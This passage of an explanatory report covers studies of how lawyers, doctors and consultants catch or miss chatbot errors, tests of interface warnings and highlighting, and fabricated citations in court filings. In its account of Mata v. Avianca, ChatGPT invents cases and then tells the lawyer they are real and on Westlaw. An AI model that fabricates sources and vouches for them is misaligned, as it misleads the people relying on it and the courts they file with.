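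Both tools improved the overall quality of four of the six assignments. The gains were about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). They came mainly from clearer, better organized and more professional writing, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except for o1-preview on a task in which students analyzed one document they were given.

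The finished assignments contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent. Students who used no AI produced about as many as those with Vincent, according to an earlier version of the paper. If every student finished every task, each tool was available for 254 assignments, so there were about four hallucinations per 100 assignments with o1-preview and one per 100 with Vincent. With such small numbers, the difference isn't conclusive. If the tools were equally prone to hallucination and each error were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

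A detection rate can't be calculated from these counts, because they include only the errors that remained in the students' final work. Eleven errors could remain because o1-preview produced 12 and the students removed one, or because it produced 110 and they removed 99. A firm choosing between the tools might care only about the final count, but it couldn't tell from that count whether its lawyers would cope with a tool that made more errors.

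#### When revision makes good work worse

How much AI helps lawyers may depend on how skilled they already are. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where the analysis did improve, the least skilled students gained most.

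A 2026 trial with about 100 law students found a similar pattern with newer tools. The researchers were Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% and that using it early on didn't reduce students' later understanding of the law. In the last phase, every student revised a memo with AI. Students often improved weaker drafts, but some made stronger drafts worse, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The researchers suggest that AI replaced careful thinking when stronger drafts got worse.

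This would be worrying for a firm whose best lawyers routinely revise their drafts with a chatbot, but some of the pattern may be a statistical effect. A draft can get a high score partly by luck, for example from a generous grader, and the next version will then tend to score closer to the average however the student revises it. Low scores tend to rise for the same reason. Everyone used AI for the revision, so the trial had no comparison group from which to estimate the size of this effect.

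### How much expertise protects

None of these trials was designed to compare experts and novices on the same wrong answers. The trial with consultants comes closest, because the researchers recorded how long each had been at the firm. Those who had been there a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand, and those who had solved the practice case were about 11 points more likely to. But these figures combine consultants with and without AI, so they show that experience and skill help people solve the case, not that either helps people resist a chatbot's wrong answer.

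In the more informative dermatology results, physicians who had already chosen the right answer kept it in 31 of 48 decisions when CORA was wrong. If the physician and CORA had both been wrong, the final answer was right in none of 44 decisions. When CORA was wrong, physicians therefore ended up with the right answer only if they had known it beforehand, and even then they gave it up about a third of the time. Being a physician seems to have helped little without knowledge of the particular question.

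The physicians might have corrected some of those 44 answers if Chanda and colleagues had let them use outside resources. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, which gave them something to defend. A doctor who reads the chatbot's answer first may never form an independent one. The trial by Everett and colleagues used both orders, but an improvement in average performance doesn't show which order protects better against a wrong answer.

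Experts' knowledge also often covers only part of what they write. A lawyer may know contract law thoroughly and still have to look up the citation for a particular case.

### What these trials leave uncertain

Errors are usually much more common in these experiments than at work. Half the recommendations in the altered group of the Pakistani trial were wrong, which may have given alert physicians a reason to distrust the rest. When errors are rare, people may check less and catch a smaller share. The average loss would still look small, because if errors occurred in 5% of cases instead of 50% and physicians responded to each in the same way, the 14-point difference would shrink to 1.4 points, although each affected patient would be at the same risk.

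It also matters which questions the errors are on. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians working alone correctly answered 73% of the questions that CORA got right, but only 52% of those it got wrong. CORA's natural errors therefore tended to be on questions that physicians also found hard. Researchers who plant errors in ordinary cases may put them where experts know the answer, and so overestimate how many errors experts would catch in practice. The consultants' case was only one task, and it could mislead in the other direction because the researchers had searched for a task that people could solve and GPT-4 couldn't.

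Most of the tasks were short and had no real consequences. The dermatologists had 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or less than two minutes each, and no patient depended on the result. At work, a doctor could examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but might also be more tired and have other patients waiting. Low stakes don't explain the consultants' errors well, because their performance could affect their bonuses and the firm told supervisors which consultants had done best.

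The trials used models that are now old (GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-preview and Llama 4 Scout), and newer ones make fewer mistakes on many of the same questions. On the larger set of questions from which Chanda and colleagues drew theirs, CORA was right 93% of the time with GPT-5, compared with 87.5% in the decisions that physicians made with Llama 4 Scout. Fewer wrong answers mean less harm only if people stay as careful as before. Researchers can't settle whether they do by repeating the consultants' trial with the same case, because a current model might solve it. They would then have to find a new case that the model gets wrong, and the result would again depend on the case they chose.

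## Warnings, highlighting and forced pauses

Professionals' knowledge only partly protects them from a chatbot's errors. Chatbot suppliers can't add to that knowledge, but they can change what users see. The table lists the main measures and the step each should affect.

| Measure | Example | Step it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | "This chatbot can make mistakes" under every answer | Doubt |
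| Expressed uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but growth seems to be 6%" | Doubt about one answer |
| Failure description | A note that the chatbot often confuses freezers with all commercial refrigeration | Doubt, and the choice of what to check |
| Highlighting | The 6% appears in red | Doubt, and the choice of what to check |
| Forced pause | The answer appears after a delay | Doubt |
| Answering first | The analyst enters an estimate before seeing the chatbot's | Reliance |
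| Implicit answer | The chatbot gives two years' sales and leaves the analyst to work out the growth | Reliance |

### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

A permanent notice is the easiest measure to add. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their minds. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

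The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial measured whether students took advice, not whether they caught errors. Students moved toward ChatGPT's advice only about half as much as people in earlier experiments moved toward advice in general, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from roughly halving the share of changed diagnoses to doubling it.

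A review by Blanchard and colleagues describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI, but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. According to the review, the evidence for general warnings is weaker and more mixed than for other measures.

One likely reason is that a notice under every answer doesn't help users decide which answer to doubt. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's statements are wrong. A user who reads the notice still knows only that each statement has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the software instead marked 80% of the wrong statements and 10% of the right ones, it would mark 40 wrong statements and 95 right ones out of 1,000. A marked statement would have about a 30% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one about a 1% chance. An analyst could then check only the 135 marked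 statements, which would include 40 of the 50 errors.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express uncertainty about a particular answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Half of these answers were wrong.

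For two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system, out of 5 |
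|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | Not applicable |
| Answers without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, so the wording seems to have prompted checking as well as doubt. But people without AI drew on such a search for 93% of their answers.

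When the system was wrong, people who saw no hedges answered correctly only 33% of the time. People in the first-person group answered correctly 52% of the time when the wrong answer was hedged and 44% when it was not. When the system was right, hedging lowered accuracy only from 92% to 89%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that wording can prevent only some of users' errors. If a system hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, users who behaved like this would still get nearly half of the hedged questions wrong.

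Stronger hedges may work better when people have a clear alternative. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people chose between relying on a model's answer to a trivia question and looking it up. They relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

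Such sensitivity to wording is useful only if a chatbot hedges mostly when it is likely to be wrong, and training doesn't ensure this. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, guidance for designers, recommends first-person hedges but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire. It advises designers to test such measures with the system's intended users.

### Describing where a chatbot fails

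A supplier or employer can also tell users what kinds of mistakes a system tends to make. In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such descriptions on people using AI for tasks in three domains. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. The review suggests that links to sources mainly make people more likely to try to check an answer, while descriptions of failures make the check more likely to succeed, but nobody has tested this distinction directly.

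A good description of a chatbot's errors should help users choose what to check. An analyst who knows that a chatbot confuses freezers with all commercial refrigeration would open the trade association's report and look at what the €2.1 billion covers. The same description would not help them spot the fabricated study of market growth, and might draw their attention away from it.

Somebody also has to discover the pattern before anyone can describe it. A firm could do this by recording the errors its staff find. The description may go out of date when the supplier replaces the model.

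### Highlighting in company summaries

An experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture came closer to ordinary office work. As described in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), 140 research professionals at Accenture had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. The researchers gave them text from ChatGPT, along with the prompts behind it, and told them to use as much or as little of the text as they liked. They could consult any available source.

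MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes three kinds of marking. Orange highlighting marked statements that might be untrue. Purple highlighting marked text that was probably right because it matched the prompt, internal databases and public sources. A passage in blue below the answer showed material from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no markings, orange and blue markings, or all three.

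People without markings missed 31% more errors in the first summary than people with markings, and 10% more in the second. If these are relative differences, the markings reduced missed errors by about a quarter in the first summary and a tenth in the second. The article doesn't report what share of the errors people caught, so those with markings may have caught nearly all of them or very few.

The effect on omissions was much larger. Without markings, participants found 17% of omissions, compared with 54% with orange and blue and 48% with all three colors. But the blue text already showed the missing material, so users only had to read it and decide that it mattered, and they still missed about half of the omissions. The blue text also covered only material in the prompt. If an analyst's prompt didn't mention a ban on the freezers' refrigerant, the blue text wouldn't show that the answer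 had left it out.

People who saw purple markings as well as orange and blue took 43% longer over the first summary than people with no markings, and 61% longer over the second. With only orange and blue, the difference in time wasn't statistically significant, but each group had only about 47 people if the researchers divided them evenly, so a modest delay could easily have gone undetected.

#### Errors without a mark

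The researchers also left some of the planted errors unhighlighted. These are the most important test for a firm thinking of buying such a tool, because marking some errors could make people less careful with everything else. But the article gives no separate result for the unmarked errors, so we don't know whether people who saw markings missed them more often.

Suppose people find 50% of errors when nothing is marked. A tool then marks half of the errors, and people find 80% of those. They miss fewer errors overall only if they still find more than 20% of the unmarked ones. If they stop reading unmarked text carefully, they could do worse with the tool than without it.

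The nearest evidence on this comes from the experiment with hedges, where hedging some answers didn't seem to make people in the first-person group less careful with the others. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, they were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. However, participants answered eight separate questions, while someone reading a long summary may skip from one orange passage to the next.

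#### What the participants learned

The finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, as measured by similarity software. MIT Sloan Management Review treats this as evidence of anchoring, though people may also have kept ChatGPT's sentences because the content was right.

The three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of what errors to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that Gosline, the MIT researcher behind the project, sees this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that the markings showed people where particular errors were without teaching them anything about errors in general. If so, their performance might fall back once the markings disappeared.

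The tool was hypothetical, and people helped place the markings. A fully automatic tool might mark more true statements and miss more false ones.

### Colored numbers in search results

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) first compared a chatbot with ordinary web search, then tested automatic highlighting. In the first experiment, 90 Americans had to pick, five times, which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links.

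People using the chatbot averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. On the first four choices, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. The researchers had picked the fifth choice because the model often gave the wrong cargo space for one of the vehicles, apparently confusing the figures for seats up and seats down. On that choice, 93% of people using the search engine were right, compared with 47% of people using the chatbot.

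Whether the chatbot gave the wrong figure depended on how people phrased the question. Of its 51 users, 27 received a wrong answer to the fifth question. None of the 27 detected the error or asked about the figure again to check it, and all of them chose the wrong vehicle. People rated the chatbot as reliable as the search engine, and gave it 4.4 out of 5 for overall experience, compared with 3.1 for the search engine.

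In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool based on GPT-3, an older model that let the researchers see the probability of each word fragment. Software colored a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For one group, it also colored the other measurements green. The tool was again likely to be wrong on the last of three choices.

| Highlighting | Right on the difficult choice |
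|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Search records show that the highlighting led people to check. Of the 31 people with highlighting who began the difficult choice with a full comparison of the two vehicles, 15 asked a useful follow-up question. On the earlier, easier choice, only five of 24 had done so. In the group without highlighting, 19 people made such a comparison on both choices, and only two asked a useful follow-up question on either.

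But the experiment made checking unusually easy. The researchers secretly supplied the model with correct measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair, so anyone who saw red and asked again was likely to get the right figure. Outside the experiment, a chatbot may repeat its mistake. This kind of highlighting also misses any wrong figure to which the model gives a high probability, and may color it green.

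### Answering first, waiting and working it out

Other measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, are meant to make people think before they can accept an answer. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested some on people making decisions about nutrition with suggestions from an AI system, and found that the measures could reduce overreliance.

Making users wait gives them time to think, but they may not use it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, a time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers, which is some reason to doubt that extra time alone would help.

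Users who answer a question themselves before seeing the chatbot's reply have something to compare it with. This method suits questions of judgment, such as which of two brands has more potential. It is less suited to facts the user doesn't know, which is why Kim and colleagues left this method out of their experiment. An analyst who doesn't know how fast freezer sales are growing could still write down a plausible range, but a wrong figure inside that range would then look confirmed.

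#### Three measures compared

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a disclaimer, highlighting and implicit answers in one experiment with 400 Americans. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be good or bad, then answered again.

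One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw advice with the words the model had been less sure of marked in red or pink. The last group saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers only logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

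| Advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% |

The people who saw plain advice had also answered before seeing it, yet they followed more than half of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own answer. Committing to an answer first therefore gives little protection when people aren't sure of it, and only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right.

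On the logic questions, all three measures reduced overreliance. Highlighting and implicit answers also seemed to increase underreliance, though this could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

That seems to contradict the trial with medical students, in which a notice made no difference, possibly because the students hardly followed ChatGPT's advice to begin with, while Bo and colleagues' participants followed it often. The disclaimer's benefit may also have been due to chance. It appeared on two logic questions but not on the jars, and it was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and none of the measures worked, at least one comparison would still look significant almost half the time.

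The highlighting worked less well here than in the experiment with SUVs, perhaps because Bo and colleagues colored words anywhere in the advice, while Spatharioti and colleagues colored only measurements. A model may give a word a low probability because several other words would do equally well, so a low probability does not necessarily indicate a doubtful fact. In an earlier study of programmers, which Spatharioti and colleagues cite, highlighting code that was likely to need editing worked better than highlighting code that the model had given a low probability.

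In the jar task, people given an implicit answer had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They moved toward better estimates 67% of the time, compared with 91% for people given plain advice, and ignored worse estimates 43% of the time, compared with 15%. The extra work mainly made them use the advice less, whether it was good or bad. It also nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first answer.

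### Lost good advice, disliked products and ignored warnings

A measure that lowers overreliance but raises underreliance is worth having only if the chatbot is wrong often enough. Based on the figures for the logic questions, highlighting would reduce wrong decisions about advice overall only if the chatbot were wrong in more than about 44% of its disagreements with the user. For implicit answers, the threshold is about 30%. If the chatbot were wrong in only 10% of the disagreements, users would make about 36 wrong decisions per 100 with plain advice, 42 with implicit answers and 47 with highlighting.

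This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, though they often aren't. A firm could reasonably accept several needless checks to prevent one error. However, participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment couldn't check the answers, so their rejections don't show what doubtful users would do at work, where they could look the answer up.

Users may also dislike a product that makes them work harder. First-person hedges made people want to use the search engine less, and Bo and colleagues' participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. In the MIT and Accenture experiment, however, highlighting had no significant effect on trust or willingness to use AI. A company that chose a design by customer satisfaction would still have little reason to add warnings. People preferred the SUV chatbot to ordinary search even though it had misled more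 than half of them on the last choice.

Most of these experiments also lasted only minutes. Half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished in less than ten minutes, while an office worker may see the same notice every day for years. People who see many unfounded warnings learn to ignore them, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users, and suggest varying them or showing them only when errors are especially likely. In 2026, Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of chatbots provided by organizations, so there is little evidence on how quickly the effect of warnings fades.

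More accurate chatbots could make alarm fatigue worse. In the earlier example, software marked 80% of wrong statements and 10% of right ones, and about 30% of the marked statements were wrong. If the chatbot's error rate fell from 5% to 1% and the software still marked the same shares of wrong and right statements, only about 7% of the marked statements would be wrong. A user would then check 13 or 14 marked statements, on average, for each error found.

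## Fabricated citations in court filings

Opposing lawyers can gain an advantage by showing that a case cited in a court filing doesn't exist. Judges look up cases before relying on them, and many of their rulings are public. Law is therefore the best-documented example of chatbot errors getting into finished work, though other fields may have just as many errors.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the limit. Judge Castel's June 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes what happened next.

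Schwartz's firm worked mainly in state courts, and its research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He asked for supporting cases, then for more, and ChatGPT made them up. It gave him only summaries and excerpts, which he quoted in the brief.

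Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases and that the few they had found didn't support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz thought the missing cases were unpublished or hard to access. The court also searched for the cases and couldn't find several of them, so in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. He submitted copies or excerpts of eight, including six that ChatGPT had invented. Castel called the legal analysis in one of these, *Varghese*, "gibberish". The decision began with one plaintiff's claim, continued with another's and stopped without a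 conclusion.

Schwartz had made some attempts to verify the cases. He confirmed two of them through the research service. He also looked up *Varghese* and couldn't find it, though it is unclear from his testimony whether he did this before filing the brief or only before submitting the copies. He asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that the cases were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases, but his firm didn't subscribe to either.

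It is uncertain whether ChatGPT's reassurance affected what Schwartz filed. In May he presented it as having misled him. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicions. Castel treated the changing explanations as evidence of bad faith. The search for *Varghese* is more instructive, because it correctly turned up nothing and Schwartz explained that away. The earlier formula for surviving errors assumes that users correct every error a check exposes, which Schwartz did not do.

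Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The penalty was largely for what they did after filing the brief. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

The judge attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text at first, with links to the cases it cited. They replaced the text with an image within days, but until then a lawyer searching either database could have come across the fake opinion.

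### What the database counts

The earlier figures on kinds of false citation come from Damien Charlotin's database of court rulings, which he began collecting in April 2025. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, more than 1,300 by April 2026 and 2,184 on October 10. By November 23 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

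Charlotin normally lists a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on false material from an AI tool. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions. Courts often infer the use of AI from the kind of error. In about four-fifths of the 50 newest entries on May 30, 2026, Charlotin listed the AI tool only as "implied", so a few entries may be cases of ordinary human carelessness.

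According to the UNC Law Library, the database had 1,058 American cases by June 2026, of which about 60% involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. The proportions are the same among the 50 newest entries, which include some from Canada and the United Kingdom. The database covers the United States best because American court records are easier to get. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

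#### A possible decline

The number of new cases seems to be falling. According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. At its current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

Some of the drop may come from delays in finding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they go by the date of the decision, the other 944 decisions in the database date from before 2026. The database held only about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, so in that case Charlotin has since found about 230 older ones. Similar additions for 2026 could erase the difference between the second and third quarters, but they would have to be large to erase the fourth-quarter drop.

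Growth in the total has also slowed, from about five decisions a day between the end of May and October 10 to three or four a day after that. This supports a real decline in rulings, unless Charlotin and the people who send him cases were searching less. But rulings come months after the filings they concern, so even a real decline is weak evidence of what lawyers are filing now.

#### Why there is no error rate

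To calculate an error rate, we would need to know how many filings were AI-assisted and how many of those contain false material, and nobody knows either number. An error gets into the database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it and Charlotin finds the decision. The 376 cases in the third quarter could come from 400 bad filings, if nearly all were caught, or from 40,000, if fewer than 1% were. If people filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents that quarter, the error rate would be 0.4% with 400 bad filings and 40% with 40,000.

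American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. The database had about 720 federal cases by June 2026, or one for every 880 pending. This ratio doesn't show how often filings written with AI contain fabricated citations, because one lawsuit can involve dozens of filings, many of them written without AI.

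Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", which is fair for the cases courts have identified. UNC Law Library finds it "somewhat chilling" that the public sees only cases where someone was caught and a court reported it. Neither view can be tested with the database, because a low count could mean few errors or poor detection.

### Which lawyers got caught

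*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, covers 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing had errors that courts or opponents attributed to AI. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were lawyers practicing alone, and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defense in 31%, and the rest fit neither category.

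Pfefferkorn says small and solo practices dominate the profession, so they would make up much of the list even if every lawyer were equally careless. The list therefore doesn't show that lawyers at small firms make more errors. To compare the risk, she would have needed to know how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. Large firms might still do better, because they can afford subscriptions to legal databases and staff to check citations. Schwartz didn't have the right subscription, and no colleague read the cases.

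The figures on tools have the same limitation. The tool is known in only 34 of the 114 cases. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT, perhaps because lawyers used it most. Six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved Lexis's, so lawyers who used specialist products still needed to check the citations. The error rates given earlier for legal research tools also support this.

### Three cases from 2026

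#### A summary that nobody compared with the transcript

A New Mexico defense lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained invented police testimony and witnesses who didn't exist, including statements that the shooter wore dark pants and a white shirt, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a September Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The state supreme court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him for disciplinary investigation.

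These errors concerned the trial rather than the law, so looking up every cited case would not have exposed them. To find them, the lawyer needed to compare the summary with the transcript, which he already had. Searching the transcript for each witness's name would probably have revealed the fictional witnesses in minutes. Invented statements attributed to real witnesses would have taken longer to find.

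#### Four signatures and no check

In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer sued the Mississippi city over legal fees, and both sides cited cases that didn't exist. The city's two briefs cited four and the plaintiff's brief cited two. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes how each brief got past two lawyers.

The lead lawyers on both sides came from other states and used AI, the city's for research and the plaintiff's for drafting. Neither verified the cases. The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output, and her research tool wasn't designed for Mississippi law. The plaintiff's lead lawyer said she didn't know what a hallucinated case was, but the judge didn't believe her.

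Each side also had a Mississippi lawyer, because the court requires lawyers from outside the state to work with a local one who remains responsible for the case. The plaintiff's local lawyer discussed the substance of drafts but didn't look up the citations. The city's local lawyer had previously let his colleague add his signature to documents he hadn't read, and he didn't read these briefs when the court's system notified him about them.

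The opposing lawyers also seem to have missed each other's false citations. Judge Sharion Aycock raised them on her own initiative after she couldn't find the cases. If she hadn't looked, both sides might have argued the motion using invented cases without anyone noticing. This is some evidence that Charlotin's database misses errors even in disputes where each side has a reason to expose the other's.

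The city's lead lawyer pointed out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for that, adopting another judge's reasoning that leniency would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to use AI without checking.

#### A brief that arrived at the last minute

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

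The local lawyer's review was supposed to be a second check, but it was unlikely to work without time to look up the cases. A firm could address this by setting an earlier deadline for getting the draft to whoever signs it. That wouldn't have been enough in Mississippi, where the plaintiff's local lawyer saw drafts in advance and still didn't check the citations.

### The duty to verify

American courts could punish these lawyers under existing law. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable case for changing it. Castel wrote that there is nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. The duty continues after filing if a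 lawyer keeps defending the argument, as Schwartz and LoDuca did.

The Mississippi court applied an objective standard under this rule, so good faith was no defense, and it held the local lawyers responsible for briefs they hadn't written. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that ignorance of AI's risks is also no excuse, citing the many news stories and training courses on the subject (AEI, *A Ceaseless Struggle Stopping Attorneys from Citing Fake AI Generated Content*).

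Some courts now also ask filers to verify or certify their filings. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. A New Mexico judge has issued an order for lawyers and self-represented people who rely on generative AI, according to Government Technology. A federal court in Missouri ordered one self-represented person to certify every future filing.

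A certificate may remind an uninformed person to check, and it makes it harder to plead ignorance later. But people sign things they haven't checked. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that his brief was true without having looked up a single case. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court should require lawyers to declare that they understand AI's fallibility, but expects some to sign the declaration and still file a bad brief. Lawyers would find it harder to sign without checking if they had to state who opened each case and when.

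### From warnings to suspensions

Sanctions vary widely. Of the 50 newest cases in the database on May 30, 12 ended in a warning and only five listed a financial penalty, ranging from 100 Canadian dollars to $22,749. Some others were still awaiting a decision on sanctions.

Fines for lawyers used to run from about $1,500 to $5,000, according to a judge cited in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, but some are now much higher. A federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500 in December 2025. The case appears to be the winery dispute described in NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), in which three briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. Paying the other side's costs can be more expensive than a fine. An Alabama lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in opponents' fees, and the judge recommended that the state bar find the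 lawyer incompetent to practice, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that American courts imposed at least $145,000 in sanctions in the first quarter of 2026. Two cases account for about 96% of this. In one, in Oregon, a lawyer had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, and in the other, a federal appeals court imposed a $30,000 fine. The total is therefore a poor guide to what a typical lawyer faces.

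Losing the right to practice may matter more to a lawyer than the fine. In Mississippi, Aycock fined the two lead lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from the district's federal court for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case. The clients lost their lawyers and their March trial date. In June 2026, another appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

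Courts are usually gentler with people who represent themselves than with lawyers. New York's state judges have not imposed large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Self-represented litigants can still lose their arguments, and sometimes their cases. In Canada, for example, the Federal Court struck out a self-represented person's memorandum that cited six fabricated cases.

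### Do sanctions deter?

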